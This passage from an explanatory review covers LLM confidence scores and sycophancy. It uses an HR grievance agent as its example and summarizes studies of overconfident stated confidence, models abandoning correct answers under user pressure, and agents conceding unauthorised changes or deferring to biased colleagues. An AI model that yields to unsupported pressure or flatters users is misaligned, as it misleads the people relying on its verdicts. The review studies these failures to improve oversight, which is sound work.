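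The operator writes the confidence question and can use the same one for every employee. But if someone later changes "How confident are you?" to "How likely is it that this is correct?", the old threshold may no longer escalate the same share of cases, and the operator would have to set it again.

### From trivia to regulations

These results come from short factual questions in English, most of which test recall of a single correct answer. The researchers changed only the instructions around each question. Employees change the question itself, and a negation or the order of two regulations can flip a verdict on the grievance case. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, and the two reasoning models behaved much like the rest, perhaps because trivia needs little reasoning.

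Stated confidence could be more or less reliable for rule conflicts than for factual questions. A prompt that contains both Regulations 10.206 and 10.213 gives the model a reason for doubt, which is usually missing when a model misremembers a fact. There are also only a few possible verdicts, so the model might consider the opposite one before stating its confidence. But each regulation supports a complete and plausible argument, and writing out one of them may raise the model's confidence in that verdict. The health experiment with contradictory web pages shows that including the conflicting text in the prompt is not enough to produce doubt, although it measured answer probability rather than stated confidence.

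An operator can test this by collecting cases whose verdict flips under equivalent wordings and checking the stated confidence for both verdicts. If both are usually above the threshold, the trigger misses most of the flips. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which verdict is right, which helps when lawyers and HR might disagree.

### What the number tracks

If stated confidence barely changes with the answer, it may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two steps. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A separate prompt then showed the model its answer and had it choose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The first prompt didn't mention this choice.

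Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the stated confidence predicted that choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, four of which reasoned before answering, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Calibrated answer probability predicted the two about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were a calibrated estimate of correctness. If a model declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers or declines, but not whether it is correct, because three in ten answers given at 70% confidence are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by answer probability. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice to answer or decline, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness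 no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

That argument assumes that answer probability captures most of the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. This is reasonable for the models without reasoning, where answer probability was the better guide to correctness, but weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better guide in four of seven comparisons. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, also point out that an answer's probability depends on the text before it, so comparisons between the two kinds of confidence depend on how the researcher measures them.

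Stated confidence still carries some information about correctness. Every model declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but among the models without reasoning the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. A trigger based on stated confidence seems to catch mainly the cases where the model would have hesitated to commit. If the HR agent is willing to commit to "no" under one wording and "yes" under another, it will probably report high confidence both times.

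The timing of the process supports the same conclusion. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model forms its confidence just after the answer, before anyone asks for it. In their main evidence, from Gemma 3 27B, they copied the model's internal state at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer when it produced the number had no more effect than a control.

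In the same model, several measures of answer probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates its answer instead of just reporting how probable the words were. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than answer probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

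A single confidence score is a poor detector of wording effects because the model evaluates the answer it just gave to the prompt it just read, and nothing requires it to consider how it would have answered a paraphrase. Its confidence may still drop if the case seems doubtful in general, but a verdict can depend on the wording without seeming doubtful.

### When the model applies the threshold itself

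Roitman's template for agents includes an instruction to escalate if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested a similar instruction on four models without reasoning, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

The researchers first showed that confidence affects whether a model answers. They pushed Gemma 3 27B's internal state towards low or high confidence, using a direction derived from answer probabilities. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Stated confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, although it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

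The models were not very efficient at choosing when to decline. When GPT-4o was allowed to decline and was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. An HR department that had to decide more than half the cases itself would expect a larger improvement.

Models declined more often when given higher explicit thresholds, but not at the confidence levels those thresholds specified. For a question on which GPT-4o's calibrated answer probability was 80%, the fitted model predicts that GPT-4o would decline half the time at a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80%. The mismatch may be partly because GPT-4o was judging itself by something other than its answer probability, but the operator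 would still get far more escalations than the threshold suggests.

With Gemma 3 27B, the problem was the wording of the instruction. Under the version written for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and tested each with a threshold of 100%, at which Gemma should practically always decline. Thirteen of them made it decline more than 80% of the time. The researchers used the best one for the main experiment, which is sensible for studying confidence but means that the Gemma results apply to wording already selected because it worked. An operator who copies a line from a handbook could get wording that works as well or as badly as any of the 20, and would have to test it to find out.

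### Where the excess confidence comes from

Stated confidence is usually too high as well as too steady. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) identify answer-independence as a main cause, meaning a model doesn't condition its confidence on the answer it gave. That fits the low sensitivity Xia and colleagues measured.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce excess confidence. They had two small three-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings, replaced each with the true answer, and selected the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. They then traced the internal connections that produced this difference. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half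 a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. The components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions. They overlapped little with the components that retrieved the fact.

It may seem odd that confidence fell when the answer became correct. A control experiment suggests why. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, one model had answered "architect". The researchers substituted the true answer "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong answer "priest" and the absurd answer "board game". Over all the selected cases, each type of substitution reduced the preference for high numbers by a similar amount:

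| Replacement for the model's own wrong answer | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

In these cases, the model was confident in its own answer and less confident in any other, whether true or false. Its confidence was therefore not fully independent of the answer, but the researchers had picked cases with a large drop, and the replacements were answers the model had not chosen. When a model flips between "yes" and "no" on a rule conflict, each verdict is its own answer at the time, so both could get the same boost in confidence.

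The wording of the confidence question mattered here too. Asking "How certain are you that it is correct?" produced a drop about three times as large as asking "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" The most important components only partly overlapped between the two questions.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably contributes to the excess. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models, with or without the chat format. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that models internally represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions. If so, a model could carry a useful signal about its accuracy that hardly affects the confidence score it writes.

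Zhao and colleagues reduced the excess by weakening ten of the components they had found. On one question set, this cut the calibration error of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.570 to 0.020. The method needs access to the model's internals, and a standard statistical correction fitted to labelled answers did about as well on that question set. Better calibration also didn't always make the scores more informative. Increasing the strength of the intervention from 0.5 to 0.6 moved the scores closer to the right average, and the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020. But the scores became less useful for telling one answer from another, and their average squared error rose from 0.146 to 0.161.

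## When does a user's objection change the model's answer?

An employee who gets "no" from the HR agent will often object, and the agent then has to answer again. The regulations and the facts haven't changed, but the conversation now also contains the agent's first answer and the employee's objection.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, trace research on user objections back to two results. Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven tasks by asking only "are you sure?", and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found a likely cause in training. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers and on scores from a second model that learns to predict those ratings. Both the raters and the second model tend to favour agreeable answers over correct ones, so training rewards agreement.

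Some later rates are lower. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and between 15% and 34% when a user insisted on something false. The models and tasks differed from those in the earlier studies, so the lower rates aren't clear evidence of progress.

The 46% figure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show whether the changes raised or lowered accuracy overall. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, note that accuracy always fell in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

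### Yielding and learning

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer even though the user has added no information, from rational updating, in which a model corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. These definitions don't cover cases where a model finds its own mistake after a bare objection, or abandons a correct answer because of false evidence.

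According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a sycophantic model updates by more than the user's message justifies. Bayes' rule gives an idealised standard for how much is justified:

odds of "no" afterwards = odds of "no" before × P(message if "no" is right) / P(message if "no" is wrong)

Suppose the HR agent is 80% sure that the dismissed employee cannot file a grievance, which is odds of four to one. It should switch to "yes" only if the employee's message is more than four times as likely when the employee can file as when they can't. Dismissed employees have a reason to object either way, so "That's wrong" falls far short of that ratio. The text of a new regulation could easily exceed it.

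Many benchmarks don't make this distinction. In SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), a model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives objections to its answers. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy. SycEval reports harmful and helpful changes separately but includes both in the overall rate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reran it on 400 questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using the strongest type of objection. SycEval's method flagged 93 cases when GPT-4o graded the answers and 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers.

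The FIGS judge, which reads the whole exchange, cleared 20 of those 40. The researchers read those 20 and found that the model had corrected a mistake in nine and, in the other eleven, had kept a right answer that the grader misread. They also applied the scoring of SYCON Bench, which counts how often a model changes sides, to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. It recorded a change in 25, of which 14 were correct updates.

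FIGS has one rule that a model should hold a supported position against a user's insistence, distress or status, and another that it should revise the position when new facts or reasons warrant that. An agent that never changed its verdict would score perfectly on a simple count of reversals, but it would break the second rule whenever an employee proved the verdict wrong.

### An objection that names an answer

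Gupta and colleagues found a different problem with SycEval. The benchmark presents an objection either before or after the model answers. SycEval reported sycophancy on math questions in 61.75% of cases when the objection came first and 56.52% when it came afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

The objections come in four strengths: a bare objection, one with a claim of expertise, one with a justification, and one with an invented citation. When a user makes one of the two weakest objections after the model's answer, they say the answer is wrong but don't name an alternative. When they object before the model answers, they have to name one, because there is no answer yet to object to. The original comparison therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an alternative.

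Gupta and colleagues created the missing version, an objection that follows the model's answer and names an alternative. They measured the follow rate, which is the share of replies whose final answer matches the one the user asserted, whether or not it is correct. The naming column below compares objections that name an answer with objections that don't, when all of them come after the model's answer. The timing column compares objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it, when all of them name an answer.

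| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 points | −33.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 points | +20.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 points | +5.7 points (not significant) |

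When the comparison controlled for whether the objection named an answer, the effect of timing was the reverse of SycEval's finding in three of the five conditions. Llama's free answers provide the best evidence that naming was responsible. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 points for the bare objection and 47.5 for the claim of expertise. The difference was only a few points for the two stronger objections, which already name an answer in SycEval's wording.

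The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the early message asks why X is the answer, while the late one says "I think the answer is X", so the two differ in phrasing as well as timing. The models are also small (three to eight billion parameters), while SycEval tested commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know how much of SycEval's five-point gap came from naming.

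The follow rate counts both giving in to wrong answers and accepting right ones. When Qwen2.5-3B was right, naming a wrong answer raised the share of replies that adopted it from 18.5% to 43.5%. When the model was wrong, naming the right answer raised corrections from 12.1% to 77.8%. For Qwen3-4B, naming an answer raised corrections from 13.8% to 42.4%, while harmful changes stayed at 1% or 2%. A high follow rate may therefore consist mostly of helpful corrections.

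In the grievance case, naming an answer may add less information than it does when there are four options. If the only verdicts are "yes" and "no", an employee who replies "That's wrong" to a "no" has already implied "yes".

### Room to reconsider

Benchmarks often require a short second answer because it is easy to grade. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that this requirement can change the result. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

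| Model and exam | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
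| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Allowing the models a longer reply mostly helped them correct more mistakes, and had much less effect on how often they yielded. But the models gave their first answers without writing any reasoning, so the second attempt was also their first chance to think. Lee didn't compare the objection with a neutral request to think again, which might have produced much of the same improvement. An agent that reasons before its first answer would probably gain less from an objection.

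Lee also derives when objections help overall. If a model is right with probability a, abandons right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). With Qwen3-4B's rates on general knowledge, the break-even accuracy is 76%. An HR agent that was right 90% of the time and had the same rates would fall to about 82% if every employee objected. On the school science questions, where Qwen3-4B changed its answers less often, the break-even accuracy was 93%, so an operator can't assume that the figure for one kind of question applies to another.

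Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, challenged eight models on trivia. The smallest Qwen model abandoned right answers five times as often as it corrected wrong ones. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B and in Llama-3.1-8B, the two rates were about equal, which the paper calls roughly neutral. But when the rates are equal, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of 50%, so challenges still lower the accuracy of a model that is right more than half the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned correct answers wrong but did not fix wrong ones.

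Whether a model rechecks its work seems to matter in newer models too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave six commercial models arithmetic problems and then had a user express an opinion or dispute the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when the user did not object, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Most replies that showed work ended on the correct side, and after an objection the model changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A measure that counts only how often a model changes its answer would classify both models as sycophantic.

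### The type of pressure and its wording

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) put five models under different kinds of pressure as they answered questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. The study kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, so a model that switched to the user's answer had yielded to the pressure. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the user's wrong one, averaged over the models.

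| What the user does | Claim arrives with the question | Claim arrives after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer as a fact | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claims authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Says that other people agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Says that they believe it | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Says that they are certain | 24.0% | 23.8% |

A flat statement worked best at changing the model's answer, and an expression of certainty worked worst. To check that this did not depend on particular sentences, the researchers wrote three more paraphrases of each message and reran part of the test, with the claim given alongside the question. Measured in log-odds, differences between types of pressure were 2.1 times as large as differences between paraphrases of the same type. Wording still had enough influence to make the ranking of the weaker types unclear.

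Averages across models also hide opposite reactions to the timing of pressure. When the pressure came after the answer instead of with the question, Grok 4.2's average rate of yielding fell from 37% to 11%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%.

Aamir and Bin Adil had to withdraw one of their findings because it depended on how the objections were worded. In an earlier study with one sentence per type of objection, emotional appeals affected a one-billion-parameter Llama model much more than simple disagreement did. With five paraphrases of each, the difference disappeared. A larger Llama model did yield more to emotional appeals, while most of the Qwen models yielded more to simple disagreement, so a type of objection can persuade one family of models and not another.

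Kim and Khashabi found that models accepted an argument more often when a user raised it in reply to the model's own answer than when the two conflicting arguments were presented side by side. Models also gave way more often when the user included detailed reasoning, even if it led to a wrong conclusion. An employee who writes a long, confident account of Regulation 10.213 may therefore persuade a model with a weak argument.

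### A direction linked to capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked inside models for the source of this behaviour. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. They recorded these lists just before a model replied to an objection. They averaged the lists that preceded a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and subtracted the average of those that preceded holding firm. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. They used only questions that had produced both outcomes, so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

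The direction counted as usable if it separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to calculate it. No model below seven billion parameters had a usable direction. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.71. The researchers then removed the direction from a model's internal states and challenged the model again. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 13.0% of its right answers, down from 17.8%. Removing the direction had no detectable effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

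This succeeded in one of the two models that passed, and even there about three quarters of the yielding remained. In Lee's experiments, pushing Qwen3-4B along a similar direction eliminated yielding when the model had to answer at once, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The direction apparently controlled whether the model changed its answer at all. An HR agent altered in this way would ignore employees' correct objections as well as their mistaken ones.

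### Models released in 2026

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured yielding and learning together in seven models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A simulated user pushed for a different answer, which was right in half of the design and wrong in the other half. The study borrows a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of cases in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it concedes to one who is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that accepts 80% of correct objections and 20% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.68. One that accepts 90% and 75% corrects more mistakes, but its d′ is only 0.61 because it also concedes to most users who are wrong.

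The GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, although a neutral request to double-check changed only 4% of its correct answers. More forceful wording made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede, which is consistent with the weak effect of certainty in the image study.

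Basta and colleagues used only questions that a model answered the same way every time. Models are less likely to be that consistent about a contested rule, so Huang and Zhang's work on moral judgments may be a better guide to the grievance case. They tested eleven commercial models on 240 short stories with two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable". They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and took the difference, which removes changes that would have happened anyway.

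| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

For ten of the models, the ranking under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. Because there are only two possible verdicts, disputing one implies the other as surely as stating it would, so the information in the message can't explain the different reactions. An operator who tests an agent only with "Are you sure?" could choose a model that changes its answer when a user says "I think I can file".

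The effects were about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts were close to evenly split than on stories where it always gave the same one. On Claude Sonnet 5's ten most uncertain stories, stating the opposite verdict raised by 92 percentage points the share of replays in which the answer changed. A model could still change an answer it had given consistently. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 initial runs but switched to "wrong" after a user expressed a fairly confident opinion. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers, even on stories where its initial verdicts were split.

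In longer conversations, current models still give in fairly often. In FIGS, a simulated user presses a model over five messages, in scenarios about work, health, relationships and other areas. Across eight recent models, between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations contained some sycophancy, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 27%. These figures include flattery and one-sided advice; models broke the rule against yielding to pressure in 33% of conversations on average. Pulipaka and colleagues favored scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

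No model broke the FIGS rule about updating on evidence. This result is encouraging, but the test was weak because in many of the conversations meant to test the rule, GPT-5.6-Luna's first answer was already right and needed no update. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut failures to resist pressure from 33% to 5% without causing any failures to update.

Basta and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama conceded to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama conceded to right users from 99% to 38%. The results probably differ from those in FIGS because right users in FIGS present evidence, while those in Basta and colleagues' experiment only assert the answer. An employee who is right but can't explain why may be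 worse off with an agent told to resist pressure.

### Four objections to the grievance verdict

Suppose the HR agent has told the dismissed employee that they cannot file a grievance. The employee could reply in any of these invented ways:

| Reply | What it adds | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| "That can't be right. Are you sure?" | Nothing about the rules or the facts | No, unless a second look reveals a mistake |
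| "I think I can file. My manager agrees." | Two opinions | No |
| "HR always allows this." | A claim about practice | Not without support |
| "The boards amended 10.213 in June. It now covers terminations." | A new rule that the agent can look up | Yes, if the text confirms it |

*Pander Score* (2026), a measure of sycophancy, treats a message as containing evidence if it offers something novel, credible and meaningful. The first reply does not, but it can still be a useful prompt to reread Regulations 10.206 and 10.213. If the agent then notices something it had missed, it has learned from the text, not from the employee's displeasure.

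The manager's opinion in the second reply is new, but it has little bearing on the case because managers don't write or approve the university's regulations. It may still influence a model's answer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) includes similar messages in its tests of a purchasing agent, such as an employee's report that a manager verbally approved an exception. The evidence on whether authority sways models is mixed. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites one study in which an endorsement attributed to a verified source reversed most correct answers, and another in which presenting the user as an expert made almost no difference.

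"HR always allows this" is the hardest of the four objections to judge. HR's habit matters little if "correct" means the best reading of the regulations, but it nearly settles the question if "correct" means what HR would decide, provided the habit exists. The employee may know of a colleague whose grievance went ahead, or may have made the claim up. The agent could ask for an example or look for earlier cases, and it has good reason to call a human if it finds neither. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* describes a sales agent that instead accepted the word of a colleague with a stake in the outcome in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it.

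Agents can do better when the rule is clear and they can check whether its condition holds. Basta and colleagues also tested their models as customer-support agents that could change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made or claimed an unauthorised change under pressure, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given in to almost everyone when it only had to answer. But that policy needed no interpretation, whereas a persistent employee can make a real argument for "yes" when two regulations conflict.

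The amendment should change the verdict, because a later rule normally overrides an earlier one, but the agent has to find the new text first. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, citing a textbook that the models couldn't open made five of the seven more likely to concede, and made four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This happened even though the cited books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave a clue to any model that recognised real textbooks. If the HR agent can't find the amendment, it should say so and keep its verdict provisional. The operator can also record the first verdict before the employee replies, so a reviewer can see what changed and which message changed it.

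## What happens to confidence when a user objects?

An agent can keep its verdict after an objection but change its confidence score. Suppose the HR agent tells the dismissed employee "no" with a confidence of 0.78, the employee replies "That can't be right", and the agent says "no" again with a confidence of 0.66. A trigger that calls a human when the score is below 0.70 would now do so, although nothing about the case has changed. If the agent instead switches to "yes" with a score of 0.85, the trigger doesn't call a human to review the new verdict. An objection without reasons is such weak evidence that it should barely change the score.

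How far real scores move depends on what the message contains and how the operator measures confidence. *Not One Belief*, by Duc-Vinh Tran, varies both and tracks four confidence signals through the same conversations.

### Contradicting the model and supplying an answer

Tran split each follow-up message into what the user does (asks again, agrees or contradicts) and any answer the message supplies. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, gave short answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then tried several follow-up messages, keeping the model's first answer to each question the same.

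| Second message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers repaired, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees and asks it to answer again | 8 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| Contradicts and supplies a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Only states a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Contradicts and supplies the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| Only states the right answer | 10 | 57 |

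When the user supplied an answer, the model moved towards it. If that answer was right, adding a contradiction made little difference. If it was wrong, the contradiction seemed to make the model more resistant, since the model lost more than twice as many right answers when the user simply stated the wrong one. A challenge that supplied no answer halved accuracy, from 60% to 30%, because it led the model to abandon right answers without suggesting anything better. Most of the right answers recorded as lost when the user supplied the right answer are automatic grading errors.

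The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which could explain why so little changed. But when the request was just "Again, briefly", the model corrected only four errors and lost twelve right answers. The pattern also held across 27 everyday paraphrases. Only about 40% of answers were wrong to begin with. Messages that supplied the right answer corrected an average of 27.5% of all answers, compared with 2.6% for messages that supplied no answer.

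After the model was asked again once, 81 errors remained. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The model had to answer briefly throughout, and Lee's experiments suggest that letting it reason at more length would have helped.

Tran also let the model abstain, and counts this as another failure because it corrected no errors. But an operator can send the abstentions to a human. The model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. About three quarters of these cases would therefore go to a human, and accuracy on the rest would be about 90%, compared with 58% across all the cases.

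Quoting a document affected the models much as a user's objection did. When the third message quoted one retrieved sentence, four models together corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors if the sentence contained the right answer and 20 of 330 if it didn't. Sentences without the right answer also turned between 22% and 70% of right answers wrong, depending on the model. An employee who pastes in a loosely relevant clause might therefore lead a model to abandon a correct verdict. However, these results come from trivia questions and may not carry over directly to regulations, which rarely state the "yes" or "no" the employee needs.

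### Four signals in the same conversation

The four signals are stated confidence, P(True), answer probability averaged over the words of the answer, and the output of a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. Tran trained the classifier to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The table gives the average change from the first answer to the second, in percentage points.

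| Second message | Stated confidence | Answer probability | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +1 | +15 |
| Agrees | −10 | +14 | 0 | +15 |
| Presses a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −26 | −3 |
| Supplies the right answer | −15 | +9 | 0 | +17 |

Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user agreed with the model or corrected it. It seems to have depended more on the length of the conversation than on what the user said. Answer probability rose, and it rose most when the user added no information. Tran interprets answer probability as a measure of how fluently the model repeats itself.

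P(True) hardly moved on average until the user pressed a wrong answer. It then fell by 85 points on right answers that flipped, by 17 points on answers that stayed wrong, and, as the overall average implies, by about 14 points on answers that stayed right. In the flipped cases, the model adopted the user's wrong answer but mostly rated it false in a separate prompt. A trigger based on P(True) would have caught many of these flips.

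The choice of signal can therefore decide whether a conversation reaches a human. Suppose stated confidence, answer probability and P(True) all start at 0.78, and the agent escalates to a human when the chosen signal falls below 0.70. If the employee only asks the agent to answer again, average shifts take the scores to 0.68, 0.92 and 0.79, so only stated confidence triggers an escalation. If the employee insists on a wrong answer, the scores become 0.61, 0.80 and 0.52. Stated confidence and P(True) then both trigger an escalation, but answer probability does not, so the agent's latest verdict is used, whatever it is.

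In the experiment, the signals started at different levels. Stated confidence averaged 0.28 on the first answers, although 59% of them were right. With an average that low, a threshold of 0.70 would have escalated at least 60% of cases before anyone objected.

The signals also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones after the user pushed for a wrong answer. The AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63, and that of the classifier, tested on questions not seen in training, fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The AUROC of P(True) stayed at about 0.86, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.73.

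Kumaran found that stated confidence follows a model's willingness to stand by its answer, which may explain the split. When Kumaran used both kinds of confidence to predict whether an answer was correct, answer probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the predictors could explain, and stated confidence typically added about 2%. An objection could plausibly make a model less willing to stand by its answer without making the words of that answer less probable.

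### What failed to replicate

Tran's most reliable finding is the effect of supplying an answer. In every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept, the model corrected at least four times as many errors when the user supplied the right answer as when the user asked again or agreed.

The pattern across the four signals is much less general, and only Qwen2.5-7B showed the exact pattern in the table. Its stated confidence fell after all four kinds of message on all six question sets, which didn't happen in any other model family with usable scores. In Phi-4, stated confidence rose after all four. Even the larger and smaller Qwen2.5 models reported slightly more confidence when the user agreed. In a later check of four other models, answer probability rose after a re-ask in three, and P(True) again barely changed.

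The classifier's score rose on answers that stayed wrong in all 24 combinations. This suggested that the classifier tracked whether the model kept its answer, not whether the answer was true. But Tran had tested the classifier on the same questions used to train it. With new questions, the result held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for the other four models.

The comparison of the four signals was also not planned in advance, and Tran describes its results as exploratory. Tran reports that both predictions made before data collection failed. The first was that persuasion would raise stated confidence, which fell instead. The second was that the classifier would identify right answers after persuasion better than stated confidence would, but its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

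An operator therefore shouldn't choose P(True) just because it did best in one small model. But the experiment is a good template for a test, because the operator can record several signals before and after the same objection and see which cross the threshold.

Such tests are still worth running on current models. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about images and then made unsupported false claims. The models abandoned right answers more often than in a control, by 6 to 73 percentage points depending on the model.

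### What happens when the model sees its own answer

Answer probability may rise when a question is repeated because the model can see its earlier answer in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the earlier answer with "xx" in some runs. Gemma 3 12B first chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured confidence as calibrated answer probability.

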